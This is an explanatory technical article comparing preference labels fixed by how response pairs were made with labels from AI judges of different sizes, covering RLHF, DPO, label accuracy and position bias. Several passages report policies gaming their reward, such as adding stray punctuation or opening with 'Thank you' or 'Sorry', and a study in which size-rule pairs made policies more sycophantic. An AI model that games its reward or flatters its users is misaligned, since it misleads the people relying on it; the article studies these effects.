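# Preference labels without a judge and with an AI judge, compared across model sizes

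## Preference pairs and where their labels come from

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons between responses. This stage usually follows pretraining, which teaches the model to continue text, and supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate good answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which gained wide attention with the release of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of human preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers use comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

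Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks one as chosen (better) and the other as rejected (worse). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model from Google, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that, as of its last update, the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, so it is the chosen response. For training, the pair does not record how much better the chosen answer is, or why.

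### From a label to a trained model

In standard RLHF, the developer first uses the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The reward model is usually a language model with its final output layer replaced by a small layer that produces the score. Training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

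$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward that the model with parameters $\phi$ gives to response $y$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the pairwise loss

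$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

A reversed label can affect training more than a correct one. If the two rewards are equal, the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the better response scores 2 points higher but the label is reversed, the loss is 2.13 and training pushes the two scores towards the wrong order. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward difference is 0.88 in magnitude for the reversed label and 0.12 for the correct one, so the reversed label has about seven times the effect on the same pair.

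The developer then uses the reward model to train the policy, which is the language model that the whole exercise is meant to improve. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

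$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily the difference counts.

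The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training pairs. A policy that moves far from that text can produce poor responses that score well. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study of AI-made labels, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) reported that their trained policies often added superfluous full stops and spaces to the end of summaries, which may be a mild case of this problem.

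Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the penalised problem, in which the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solved for the reward, this gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

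where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

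Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs no sampling during training and is much simpler to run. It still assumes that a single hidden score explains every preference.

In both losses, the label determines only which response is $y_c$ and which is $y_r$, so a developer can change the source of the labels without changing the rest of the training code.

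### People, AI judges and construction

Preference labels originally came from people. An annotator reads the prompt and both responses and picks one. Human labels are also the usual standard for checking other labels, although annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. Lee and colleagues cite figures showing that annotators agreed with one another only 73–77% of the time on a set of summary comparisons from OpenAI. Lambert characterises human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and synthetic data as the reverse. In training, random errors tend to average out over many pairs, but a shared bias does not.

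An AI judge is a language model that reads both responses and chooses the better one. Training on such labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The judge can be a much stronger model than the policy, or the same model that wrote the responses. Its labels can also reflect uncertainty. Lee and colleagues train the reward model on the probabilities the judge assigns to the answers "1" and "2", such as 0.6 and 0.4, instead of on a single winner.

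Labels by construction come from how the developer generated the two responses, so they require no comparison. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives a model the same request with contrasting prompts, such as one asking for a harmless answer and one for a harmful answer, and marks the first output as chosen. The size rule labels a larger model's response better than a smaller model's. In the South African example, it would have favoured GPT-4's answer over that of the much smaller Flan-T5-XXL, which matches the human label, but such a match is not guaranteed. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that models follow instructions imperfectly and that sampling is random, so the response to the "good" prompt is sometimes the worse of the two. Constructed labels also give a pair in which the contrast failed the same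 weight as one in which it succeeded.

### Four roles for a model

An experiment on preference labels uses up to four models besides the reward model. The generator writes the responses in the pairs, and the judge, if there is one, labels them. The policy is trained using the labeled pairs. The evaluator, which may be a person or a model, compares the finished policies. One model can fill several of these roles. The reward model differs from the judge in that it learns to predict the labels the judge supplies.

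| Role | Yang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues (summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | LLaMA, 7B or 30B | Existing set of summary pairs |
| Judge | Same LLaMA model as the generator | PaLM 2, in several sizes |
| Policy | LLaMA-7B | PaLM 2 Extra-Small |
| Evaluator | People and GPT-4 | People |

LLaMA and PaLM 2 are model families from Meta and Google, and 7B means seven billion parameters. The main method in the first column does not use the judge. Yang and colleagues used it in the RLAIF comparison runs and in a variant where it relabelled the pairs from contrasting prompts.

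"Model scale" can refer to any of these roles, and papers do not always specify which. Yang and colleagues increase the generator and the judge together from 7B to 30B and keep the policy at 7B. A larger judge may be better at telling similar responses apart. A larger generator may follow the contrasting prompts more closely, or write pairs that are easier or harder to rank. If the advantage of constructed labels changes between the two sizes, the experiment cannot show whether the judge or the generator caused it. Lee and colleagues test the effect of the judge more cleanly, since they replace a large judge with a small one and keep the summary pairs and the policy the same.

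*AIR* (2025), an analysis of preference datasets, varies the annotations, instructions and response pairs in separate experiments. Each run uses the same 8B starting model, 30,000 pairs and one pass of DPO, so a difference in the result points to the part of the data that changed. Results can also depend on the evaluator. In the 30B runs of Yang and colleagues, human annotators and GPT-4 disagreed about which policy wrote the better story outlines.

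### Cost, label accuracy and win rate

Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a pair of summaries cost $0.67 with a human and $0.06 with GPT-4 at 2023 prices. The GPT-4 figure covers running the model on each pair twice, once with the responses in each order. Neither figure includes training annotators or setting up the judge. The gap has since widened. For 2026, Lambert gives about $1 to more than $10 for a human label and less than one cent for an AI label. A constructed label costs nothing beyond generating the two responses, which labelling with an AI judge also requires.

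Label accuracy is the share of pairs on which a label agrees with a reference, usually a human preference:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\ell_i = h_i\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $\ell_i$ is the label under test for pair $i$, $h_i$ is the reference label, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 50%. The ceiling is well below 100% where people disagree among themselves, so the 78% that the best judge of Lee and colleagues reached on summaries is close to what one person achieves in predicting another. That comparison is somewhat generous to the judge, because the test kept only pairs on which the human annotator had been confident. Accuracy always belongs to a label source and a set of pairs together. Two sources tested on different pairs may differ simply because one set was easier.

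Win rate is the share of comparisons in which an evaluator prefers one policy's output to another's, and 50% means no difference. It is the measure closest to what a developer wants, but with 1,000 comparisons, chance alone can move a result near 50% by about three percentage points in either direction. Evaluators also tend to favour longer answers. In the Google study, 71% of the time people preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to those of a baseline that had only supervised fine-tuning, but the figure fell to 59% after a statistical correction for length.

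Label accuracy and win rate usually move together, and they did when Lee and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in the instructions to the judge. The more detailed instructions raised label accuracy from 76.1% to 78.0%, and people preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time (55% after the length correction). But the reward model used to train that policy agreed with held-out human preferences only 74.2% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the other reward model. Two policies are too few to establish how much win rate changes with each point of accuracy, but the experiment suggests that accuracy figures for labels or reward models can't replace training the policy and comparing what it writes.

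A label fixed in advance needs no extra model call and is correct as long as the generator did what the prompt or the size rule assumes. Labeling with an AI judge requires one, and the label is correct as long as the judge can tell the two responses apart. When do labels fixed in advance produce a better policy than labels from an AI judge, and does the answer change as the judge grows from 7B parameters to a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o?

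## Labels fixed by how the pair was made

To fix a label in advance, developers make the two responses differ by changing the wording of the prompt, the examples that precede it, or the size of the model, or by adding a deliberate error. In every case they have to know, before anyone reads the responses, which one is likely to be better.

### Contrasting prompts

For each task, Yang and colleagues start with a pretrained model that has had no preference training and about 40,000 prompts. Most are conversations that stop where the assistant is due to reply. Each prompt $p$ gets a positive version $p_+$, which asks for the wanted quality, and a negative version $p_-$, which asks for its opposite. On the harmlessness task they make each pair as follows:

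1. Draw one of 16 pairs of phrases at random, for example "(thoughtful response)" and "(thoughtless response)".
2. Insert the first phrase at the start of the assistant's coming turn to make $p_+$, and the second phrase in the same place to make $p_-$.
3. Insert the opposite phrase on all the assistant's earlier turns. In $p_+$, the earlier turns therefore carry "(thoughtless response)" and only the last carries "(thoughtful response)".
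4. Sample one response to each prompt from the same model.
5. Mark the response to $p_+$ as chosen and the response to $p_-$ as rejected.

The third step is meant to increase the contrast. A pretrained model continues text, so changing the description between the earlier turns and the last one probably signals that the next reply should differ from the earlier ones. The developer checks only the format of the output. If a response does not end properly, the model tries again up to five times, and if every attempt fails, the developer skips the prompt.

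In one conversation, a person wants to ruin somebody's reputation and the assistant has already suggested forging a document. LLaMA-7B replied that the plan was a bad idea and the accusation was probably false when given the positive prompt, but told the person to go ahead when given the negative prompt. When the model answered the plain prompt twice, both replies helped with the plan, so an AI judge had little basis for preferring either one.

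Yang and colleagues wrote the 16 phrase pairs to match 16 judging instructions from Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method in which a model judges harmlessness. This kept the wording similar when they compared the two kinds of label. For helpfulness they used only one pair, "(giving a helpful response)" and "(giving an unhelpful response)". For story outlines they used three pairs, covering interest, structure and relevance to the premise. In the negative prompt for relevance, the assistant announces an outline on a slightly different topic.

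Yang and colleagues give two criteria for designing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the wanted quality, and the two prompts should otherwise look as similar as possible. If the positive prompt were a long, courteous paragraph and the negative one a curt line, the responses might differ in length and tone as well as in harmlessness, and the reward model would learn all three differences. They found that making the prompts more similar was often more worthwhile than strengthening the contrast, because training amplified even small hints. When LLaMA-7B wrote the responses, the resulting policies clearly beat policies trained on that model's own judgements.

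### Ranking by model size and prompt

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, create the contrast between answers by varying the model's size and the example conversations that precede the question. Their method, ALMoST, starts with 10,000 questions that LLaMA-30B wrote from a few handwritten examples. Five set-ups of LLaMA then answer every question. Four use standard example conversations, which Anthropic researchers wrote to show a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The fifth uses three examples that Kim and colleagues rewrote to be longer, better formatted and more responsive to the question.

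The ranking assumes that larger models, more examples and better examples each lead to better answers. To test this, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each set-up's answers with those of Alpaca-7B, an open model trained on the outputs of OpenAI's InstructGPT. They used 80 questions and showed each pair of answers in both orders, for 160 verdicts per set-up.

| Assumed rank | Model | Examples in the prompt | Wins against Alpaca-7B | Ties | Losses |
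|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLaMA-30B | 3 rewritten | 77 | 13 | 70 |
| 2 | LLaMA-30B | 5 standard | 39 | 21 | 100 |
| 3 | LLaMA-13B | 3 standard | 17 | 17 | 126 |
| 4 | LLaMA-7B | 3 standard | 12 | 14 | 134 |
| 5 | LLaMA-7B | 1 standard | 12 | 15 | 133 |

The top three set-ups fall in the assumed order. The bottom two performed almost identically, so a label on a pair from those two is probably close to a guess. Example quality also mattered more than model size. LLaMA-7B with the rewritten examples won 52 comparisons, against 39 for LLaMA-30B with the standard ones, so a rule based on size alone would have ranked them in the wrong order.

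Five ranked responses give ten possible pairs, so 10,000 questions could supply up to 100,000. The final training set has 13,687. Kim and colleagues write that their assumptions are "often wrong" because sampling is random, and that unfiltered pairs made the training of the reward model unstable. Their first filter follows fixed rules. It discards responses that contain or begin with phrases such as "I don't know", and it keeps a pair only if the chosen response is long enough:

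$$|y_c| > |y_r| \quad\text{or}\quad |y_c| > M - \tfrac{1}{2}S$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of a response in characters, and $M$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the response lengths for that question. The second condition allows some pairs whose chosen response is shorter, so that the reward model does not simply learn to favour length. A second filter keeps a pair only if a reward model trained on Stack Exchange answers agrees with the label.

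The fixed ranking can put a non-answer above an answer. On a question about the most widely spoken language in South America, it placed LLaMA-30B with standard examples, which replied that it did not know offhand and would search the web, above LLaMA-7B, which answered "Spanish." One of the standard examples includes a reply that recommends looking something up, which may have led to the non-answer. On a request for facts about the moon, LLaMA-13B responded with a question about what the person would like to know, and LLaMA-7B gave a short description. The length condition removed that pair.

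Kim and colleagues then removed the filters and measured how often the resulting reward model agreed with human choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data. It agreed on 65.2% of pairs with both filters, 63.3% without the Stack Exchange model, and 55.5% without the fixed rules. Always choosing the longer response scores 59.4% on the same test, which is better than the reward model trained without the fixed rules. It is unclear whether the 55.5% run still used the Stack Exchange model, but either way the raw ranking was a poor source of labels.

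The filtered pairs gave 65.2%, the same as 11,738 human-labelled comparisons of single-turn conversations. The full human set of 43,835 comparisons gave 71.8%. A reward model trained only on Stack Exchange data reached 63.7%, so the filtered pairs added only 1.5 points.

To train a policy, Kim and colleagues had LLaMA-30B write simulated conversations and used the reward model to pick the best of four replies at each turn. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 20,000 of these conversations, then trained it further with PPO to produce ALMoST. Annotators preferred ALMoST to Alpaca 55.0% of the time and to Dolly-v2, an open model trained on human-written demonstrations, 58.5% of the time (58.8% in the body of the paper), with ties counted separately. Against Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations, ALMoST won 25% of comparisons and tied another 25%.

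These win rates are weak evidence about the labels themselves, because the models differ in training data and method, and Dolly-v2 also has a different base model. A more direct test compares two versions of LLaMA-7B, each fine-tuned on simulated conversations made with the rewritten examples. The reward model selected the replies in one version's conversations but not in the other's. GPT-4 preferred the version with selection to Alpaca 54.3% of the time, and the version without it 40.0% of the time. The constructed labels therefore carried useful information. Neither test shows whether an AI judge would have labelled the same responses better.

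### The size rule alone

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, keep the comparison by size and leave out the example conversations and the filters. They take the 271,000 prompts of Tülu 3, an open recipe for training models after pretraining, and proceed as follows:

1. Generate a response to each prompt with a small instruction-tuned model, such as Qwen 2.5 3B.
2. Generate another response to the same prompt with the next smaller model in the same family, here Qwen 2.5 1.5B.
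3. Mark the larger model's response as chosen.
4. Train the policy on the pairs with DPO.

No step checks whether the larger model's response is better. Using two models from the same family probably helps keep style and formatting similar, much as matched wording does for contrasting prompts. The two models also need to differ in ability on the prompts used, which a difference in parameter count does not ensure.

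In one variant, the policy is the larger model. Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 prompts, paired each answer with one from Llama 3.2 3B, and trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers. No chosen response could be better than what the policy already wrote, yet training still helped slightly. Both models always chose the most probable next word, which removed sampling randomness, but some labels were still wrong because a smaller model sometimes answers correctly when a larger one doesn't.

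*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a full open training recipe that combines size-rule pairs with pairs labelled by a GPT judge. How well the rule works may depend on which generators a developer picks. In experiments on policies of roughly 1B parameters, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports smaller gains from a single fixed pair of generators than from a mixed preference dataset.

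### Degraded and mismatched responses

A developer can also leave the chosen response alone and make the rejected one worse. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) does this for mathematics. A 1.5B reasoning model answered 5,000 problems from a fine-tuning dataset to supply the rejected responses. A program then discarded every response whose final answer matched the known solution, which left 2,475 pairs. About half of the responses intended as bad therefore had correct final answers and would have been mislabeled without the check. The check needs no judge because the solutions are known, but most requests to a chatbot have no known solution.

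*LookAlike* (2025) describes how to construct pairs by mismatch, using wrong options in multiple-choice mathematics questions. Teachers want each wrong option to reflect a particular student error. Given a description of an error, the chosen response is the option that results from it, and the rejected responses are the other wrong options for the same question. All the responses are wrong answers, and the label records only which one fits the description. The number of pairs depends on how many errors and options people have written, so *LookAlike* adds generated ones.

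How different the two responses should be is disputed. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some researchers try to maximise the quality gap while others prefer small, specific differences. It derives an ideal source of rejected responses for DPO, on the assumption that the chosen ones come from the reference policy. Its condition can be rearranged as

$$\pi_{\text{rej}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

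where $\pi_{\text{rej}}$ is the distribution that supplies the rejected responses, $\pi^*$ is the policy the developer hopes to reach, and $\beta$ is the coefficient from the DPO loss. The rejected responses should thus come from a model like the reference policy that more often writes what the target policy would avoid. Nobody has $\pi^*$ before training, so a negative prompt or a smaller model has to stand in for this distribution. The formula does suggest that a rejected response should be bad in the specific way that training is meant to correct.

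*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that once the chosen and rejected responses differ enough in quality, making the rejected response worse may add little. It also argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. That claim is hard to reconcile with the results of Geng and colleagues, whose policies improved even when the chosen responses came from weaker models.

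Making a pair by slightly editing a good response would keep length and tone almost constant, so the label would reflect little except the edit. Geng and colleagues mention targeted corruptions and light human edits only as future work. Most of the evidence on constructed labels comes from pairs made with contrasting prompts or models of different sizes.

### Reversed pairs

In Geng and colleagues' main dataset, the size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so the 19.5% disagreement rate is only a rough estimate of how often the size rule is wrong.

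Reversed labels weaken what the reward model learns before they mislead it. Suppose that one kind of response is better than another, and that a label says so with probability $q$. Under the pairwise loss, the best difference in reward between the two kinds is

$$\Delta r = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The learned difference is 2.9 at $q = 0.95$, 1.4 at $q = 0.8$ and 0.2 at $q = 0.55$. Its sign stays correct as long as more than half of the labels are right.

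This calculation assumes that the errors are random. If a larger model tends to decline questions that a smaller one answers, its refusals are repeatedly labeled as the chosen responses, and the reward model learns to score refusals highly. The keyword filter in ALMoST addresses this only for the phrases on its list.

### Accidental markers

An accidental marker is a feature that appears more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones but is not the quality the developer wants. Suppose 40% of chosen responses and 2% of rejected ones begin with an apology, independently of each other. In pairs where only one response has the apology, that response is the chosen one 97% of the time. By the formula above, a reward model based only on this feature would give a response about 3.5 extra points for the apology, which the policy can add with a single word.

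Yang and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments. Several of the judging instructions they started from mention politeness. When their phrase pairs did too, the policy quickly learned to begin most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which raised its reward. They removed many of the references to politeness. In a separate experiment, they used four phrase pairs about harm alone, such as "(non-toxic response)" and "(toxic response)". GPT-4 still judged the policy less harmful than the baselines, but the policy's replies were often irrelevant to the conversation. The phrases didn't mention relevance, and irrelevant replies are seldom harmful.

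Length often distinguishes chosen from rejected responses. *Olmo 3* reports that the 80th percentile of the length difference between them was 564 tokens (words or parts of words) in its unfiltered size-rule pairs and 538 in the pairs that a GPT judge had labelled. Using an AI judge therefore does not avoid the problem.

Other markers are harder to find. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models of 7B or 8B parameters to be safer. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model under training wrote the rejected ones. The training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the two sets of responses with hardly any overlap. The models had apparently learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing. Of the 100 harmful requests tried on each trained model, between 30% and 66% succeeded, depending on the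 model. When the model under training wrote both responses and a reward model picked the better one, between 1% and 29% succeeded.

That comparison changes both the labelling and the source of the responses. A third condition helps to separate their effects: when the reward model chose from the responses of 11 models, including GPT-4o, harmful requests succeeded 4% to 39% of the time. Selection by a reward model therefore accounts for much of the improvement, and using responses from a single model adds to it. The conditions scored about the same on general benchmarks such as MMLU, which tests knowledge across many subjects, so a developer who ran only those benchmarks would have missed the difference.

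Wang and colleagues also tried to identify the marker. With pairs that set responses chosen by people against the policy's own, 51% of the harmful requests succeeded. The rate was 49% when they matched the average length of the two sides, 60% when they removed formatting quirks, and 53% when they matched relevance to the prompt. None of these three differences was the main cause.

Choosing a larger model from the same family does not remove the problem. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of the size rule in which larger models from the policy's own family wrote the chosen responses and the policy wrote the rejected ones. Between 33% and 69% of the harmful requests succeeded, no better than with GPT-4o. In the main recipe of Geng and colleagues, the policy writes neither response, so the result may not fully apply. Contrasting prompts should leave fewer such markers because one model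 writes both responses, but Wang and colleagues did not test them. The size rule can also pass on a trait of the larger model that nobody selected for. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference pairs on neutral subjects can make a policy more likely to agree with its user. In some of its pairs, for example, responses from Qwen3 32B are chosen over those from Qwen3 0.6B. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses appears to reverse the effect. Reading the pairs might not reveal the trait, since the prompts are unrelated to agreement.

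### Qualities that a prompt cannot produce

Contrasting prompts work only if the generator can act on the difference between them. If the positive prompt is no more likely than the negative one to produce the wanted quality, the label is right half the time and the policy learns nothing about that quality from the pairs. Factual accuracy is a likely example, because adding "(correct response)" to the prompt does not give a model an answer it lacks. The model can write something false on request, but the pair then contrasts a requested error with an unintended one, and the policy may learn only to avoid text that looks deliberately wrong.

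The developer must also be able to describe the desired trait in words. Yang and colleagues divided the quality of a story outline into interest, structure and relevance because they could write a phrase for each. Anything else that makes an outline good, such as a convincing ending, affects the labels only if it accompanies one of those three.

The size rule needs no description of the desired behavior, which makes it useful for broad improvement on tasks where larger models are generally better. However, it cannot target a particular quality. A developer who wants shorter answers, or a policy that disagrees with its users more readily, would first have to find two models that differ in that respect, and the larger model may well be the worse one.

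## Labels from an AI judge, and how they improve with the judge's size

A developer can target a particular quality, such as brevity, by writing it into an AI judge's instructions. The two responses being compared can come from the same model and the same prompt, so the developer does not know in advance which is better.

### From two responses to a soft label

Lee and colleagues used instruction-tuned PaLM 2 models as judges, with no extra training for the task. With their most accurate prompt for summaries, they labelled each pair as follows:

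1. Give the judge its instructions, the original post and two summaries, numbered 1 and 2. The detailed instructions define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.
2. Ask the judge to explain which summary is better, and let it write out its reasoning.
3. Add that reasoning to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=".
4. Read the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token, and rescale them to sum to one.
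5. Swap the order of the summaries, repeat the process and average the two results.

The second and third steps are optional. For two responses $A$ and $B$, the final label is

$$p_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{“1”}\mid A\text{ shown first}) + P(\text{“2”}\mid B\text{ shown first})\big]$$

If the judge gives $A$ a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, $p_A$ is 0.6. This is a soft label, because it records a degree of preference as well as a winner. The reward model then learns from the loss

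$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p_A \log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p_A)\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_\phi(x,A) - r_\phi(x,B)$$

which is lowest when $\Delta = \log\big(p_A/(1-p_A)\big)$. A label of 0.6 asks for a reward difference of 0.41, and a label of 0.5 asks for none. A pair that the judge cannot decide therefore has little influence on the ranking. The standard DPO loss has no place for $p_A$, so a developer who uses it has to reduce the soft label to a single winner.

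The method goes back to *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) applied it to harmlessness. They wrote 182,831 comparisons as multiple-choice questions, with the two responses as options (A) and (B). Both responses came from the model they were about to train further. Each question included one of 16 principles, picked at random, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Varying the principle made the reward model more robust. For helpfulness, they still used human labels.

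Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from single winners when the judge answered without written reasoning. They suspect this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers given 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Written reasoning undermines this calibration, because once a model has written that response A is better, it gives A a probability close to 1, even if the two responses were nearly equal. They therefore limited the labels produced with written reasoning to between 0.4 and 0.6. By the formula above, this caps the target reward difference at 0.41, whereas a label of 0.99 would set it at 4.6. Without the limit, the trained policies gave more extreme responses.

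### Accuracy and position bias

Lee and colleagues compared judges of three sizes on pairs of summaries that human annotators had been confident about. They also swapped the order of the summaries in each pair and counted how often each judge chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary.

| Judge | Label accuracy | Same position chosen in both orders | Position chosen in those cases |
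|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% | Second, 99% of the time |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% | Second, 91% of the time |
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% | First, 94% of the time |

Google did not publish parameter counts for these models, so the table gives an order of sizes without a scale.

The smallest judge's choice depended on the order of the summaries in more than half of the pairs. Averaging the two passes stops this bias from favouring either summary, but it can't create a preference that the judge doesn't have. For example, if a judge gives 0.9 to whichever summary comes second, the averaged label is exactly 0.5. In practice, the two passes seldom cancel completely, and the label's small distance from 0.5 determines which summary counts as the winner.

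We can roughly estimate the effect of position bias by assuming that each judge is right half the time on pairs where its choice changes with the order of the summaries. The Extra-Small judge must then have been right on about 79% of the pairs where it chose the same summary in both orders, compared with 80% for Small and 84% for Large. On that assumption, position bias accounts for about 11 of the 15 percentage points between the smallest and largest judges. The 79% figure probably overstates the Extra-Small judge's ability relative to the others, since the pairs on which it was consistent were likely the easier ones.

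Bai and colleagues had found a similar trend, with accuracy rising as models grew to 52B parameters. They tested the models on 438 comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, including 217 they wrote to be harder than an earlier set. Written reasoning helped the larger models significantly. With it, the largest models came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that models above 52B would match them. The researchers wrote the comparisons and ranked the responses themselves, so accuracy means agreement with them, not with a wider group of annotators.

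Better prompts improved accuracy much less than a larger judge did. Lee and colleagues found that the best prompt beat the basic one by one to three points on each of three tasks. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1%, but adding eight lowered accuracy on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. Sampling 16 pieces of reasoning and averaging the resulting labels reduced accuracy on summaries from 78.0% to as little as 72.8%. Bai and colleagues, using different models and questions, saw a small gain from averaging five. Lee and colleagues ran their prompt tests with the Large judge, so a small judge might respond differently.

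### What small judges can do now

PaLM 2 dates from 2023. More recent tests include harder pairs and many more models, and they show a large difference between prompting a small model to judge and training one to do it.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected 350 pairs of responses on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding for *JudgeBench*. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, one correct and one wrong. The correct label therefore comes from the known solution to the problem, not from human preference. With the same judging prompt, Llama 3.1 scored 40.9% at 8B parameters, 52.3% at 70B and 56.9% at 405B. GPT-4o scored 56.6%.

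Judges can score below 50% because the test penalizes position bias. Each judge sees the pair in both orders and gets no credit if it picks a different response each time. A judge that picked at random would score 25%, and one that always picked whichever response came second would score zero. Averaging the probabilities from the two passes would probably raise the 8B model's accuracy above 40.9%.

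Training helps a small judge a great deal. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that Skywork, an AI company, trained to compare responses scored 53.4%, slightly above the 70B model without such training. Skywork's 8B reward model scored 62.3%, and a 2B reward model based on Google's Gemma scored 59.4%, both above GPT-4o and the 405B Llama. Reward models have an advantage in this comparison because they score each response separately, so the order of the responses cannot affect them, and guessing would give them 50%.

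Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, did best. o3-mini, whose parameter count OpenAI has not disclosed, scored 70.6% on its low reasoning setting and 80.9% on its high one, which makes it reason for longer. The gain makes sense because a judge that cannot find the answer to questions like these has little else to judge by. In line with this, when Tan and colleagues asked several models to solve the problems as well as judge the answers, GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly.

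*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests judges and reward models on 1,865 prompts from six areas. On most prompts, the model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The table compares three Skywork reward models with two of the strongest general models of the time.

| Model | How it judges | Average | Mathematics | Precise instructions |
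|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Trained reward model | 84.1 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 79.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted | 76.5 | 74.9 | 41.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | Trained reward model | 75.5 | 73.2 | 46.3 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.2 3B | Trained reward model | 74.7 | 69.4 | 45.6 |

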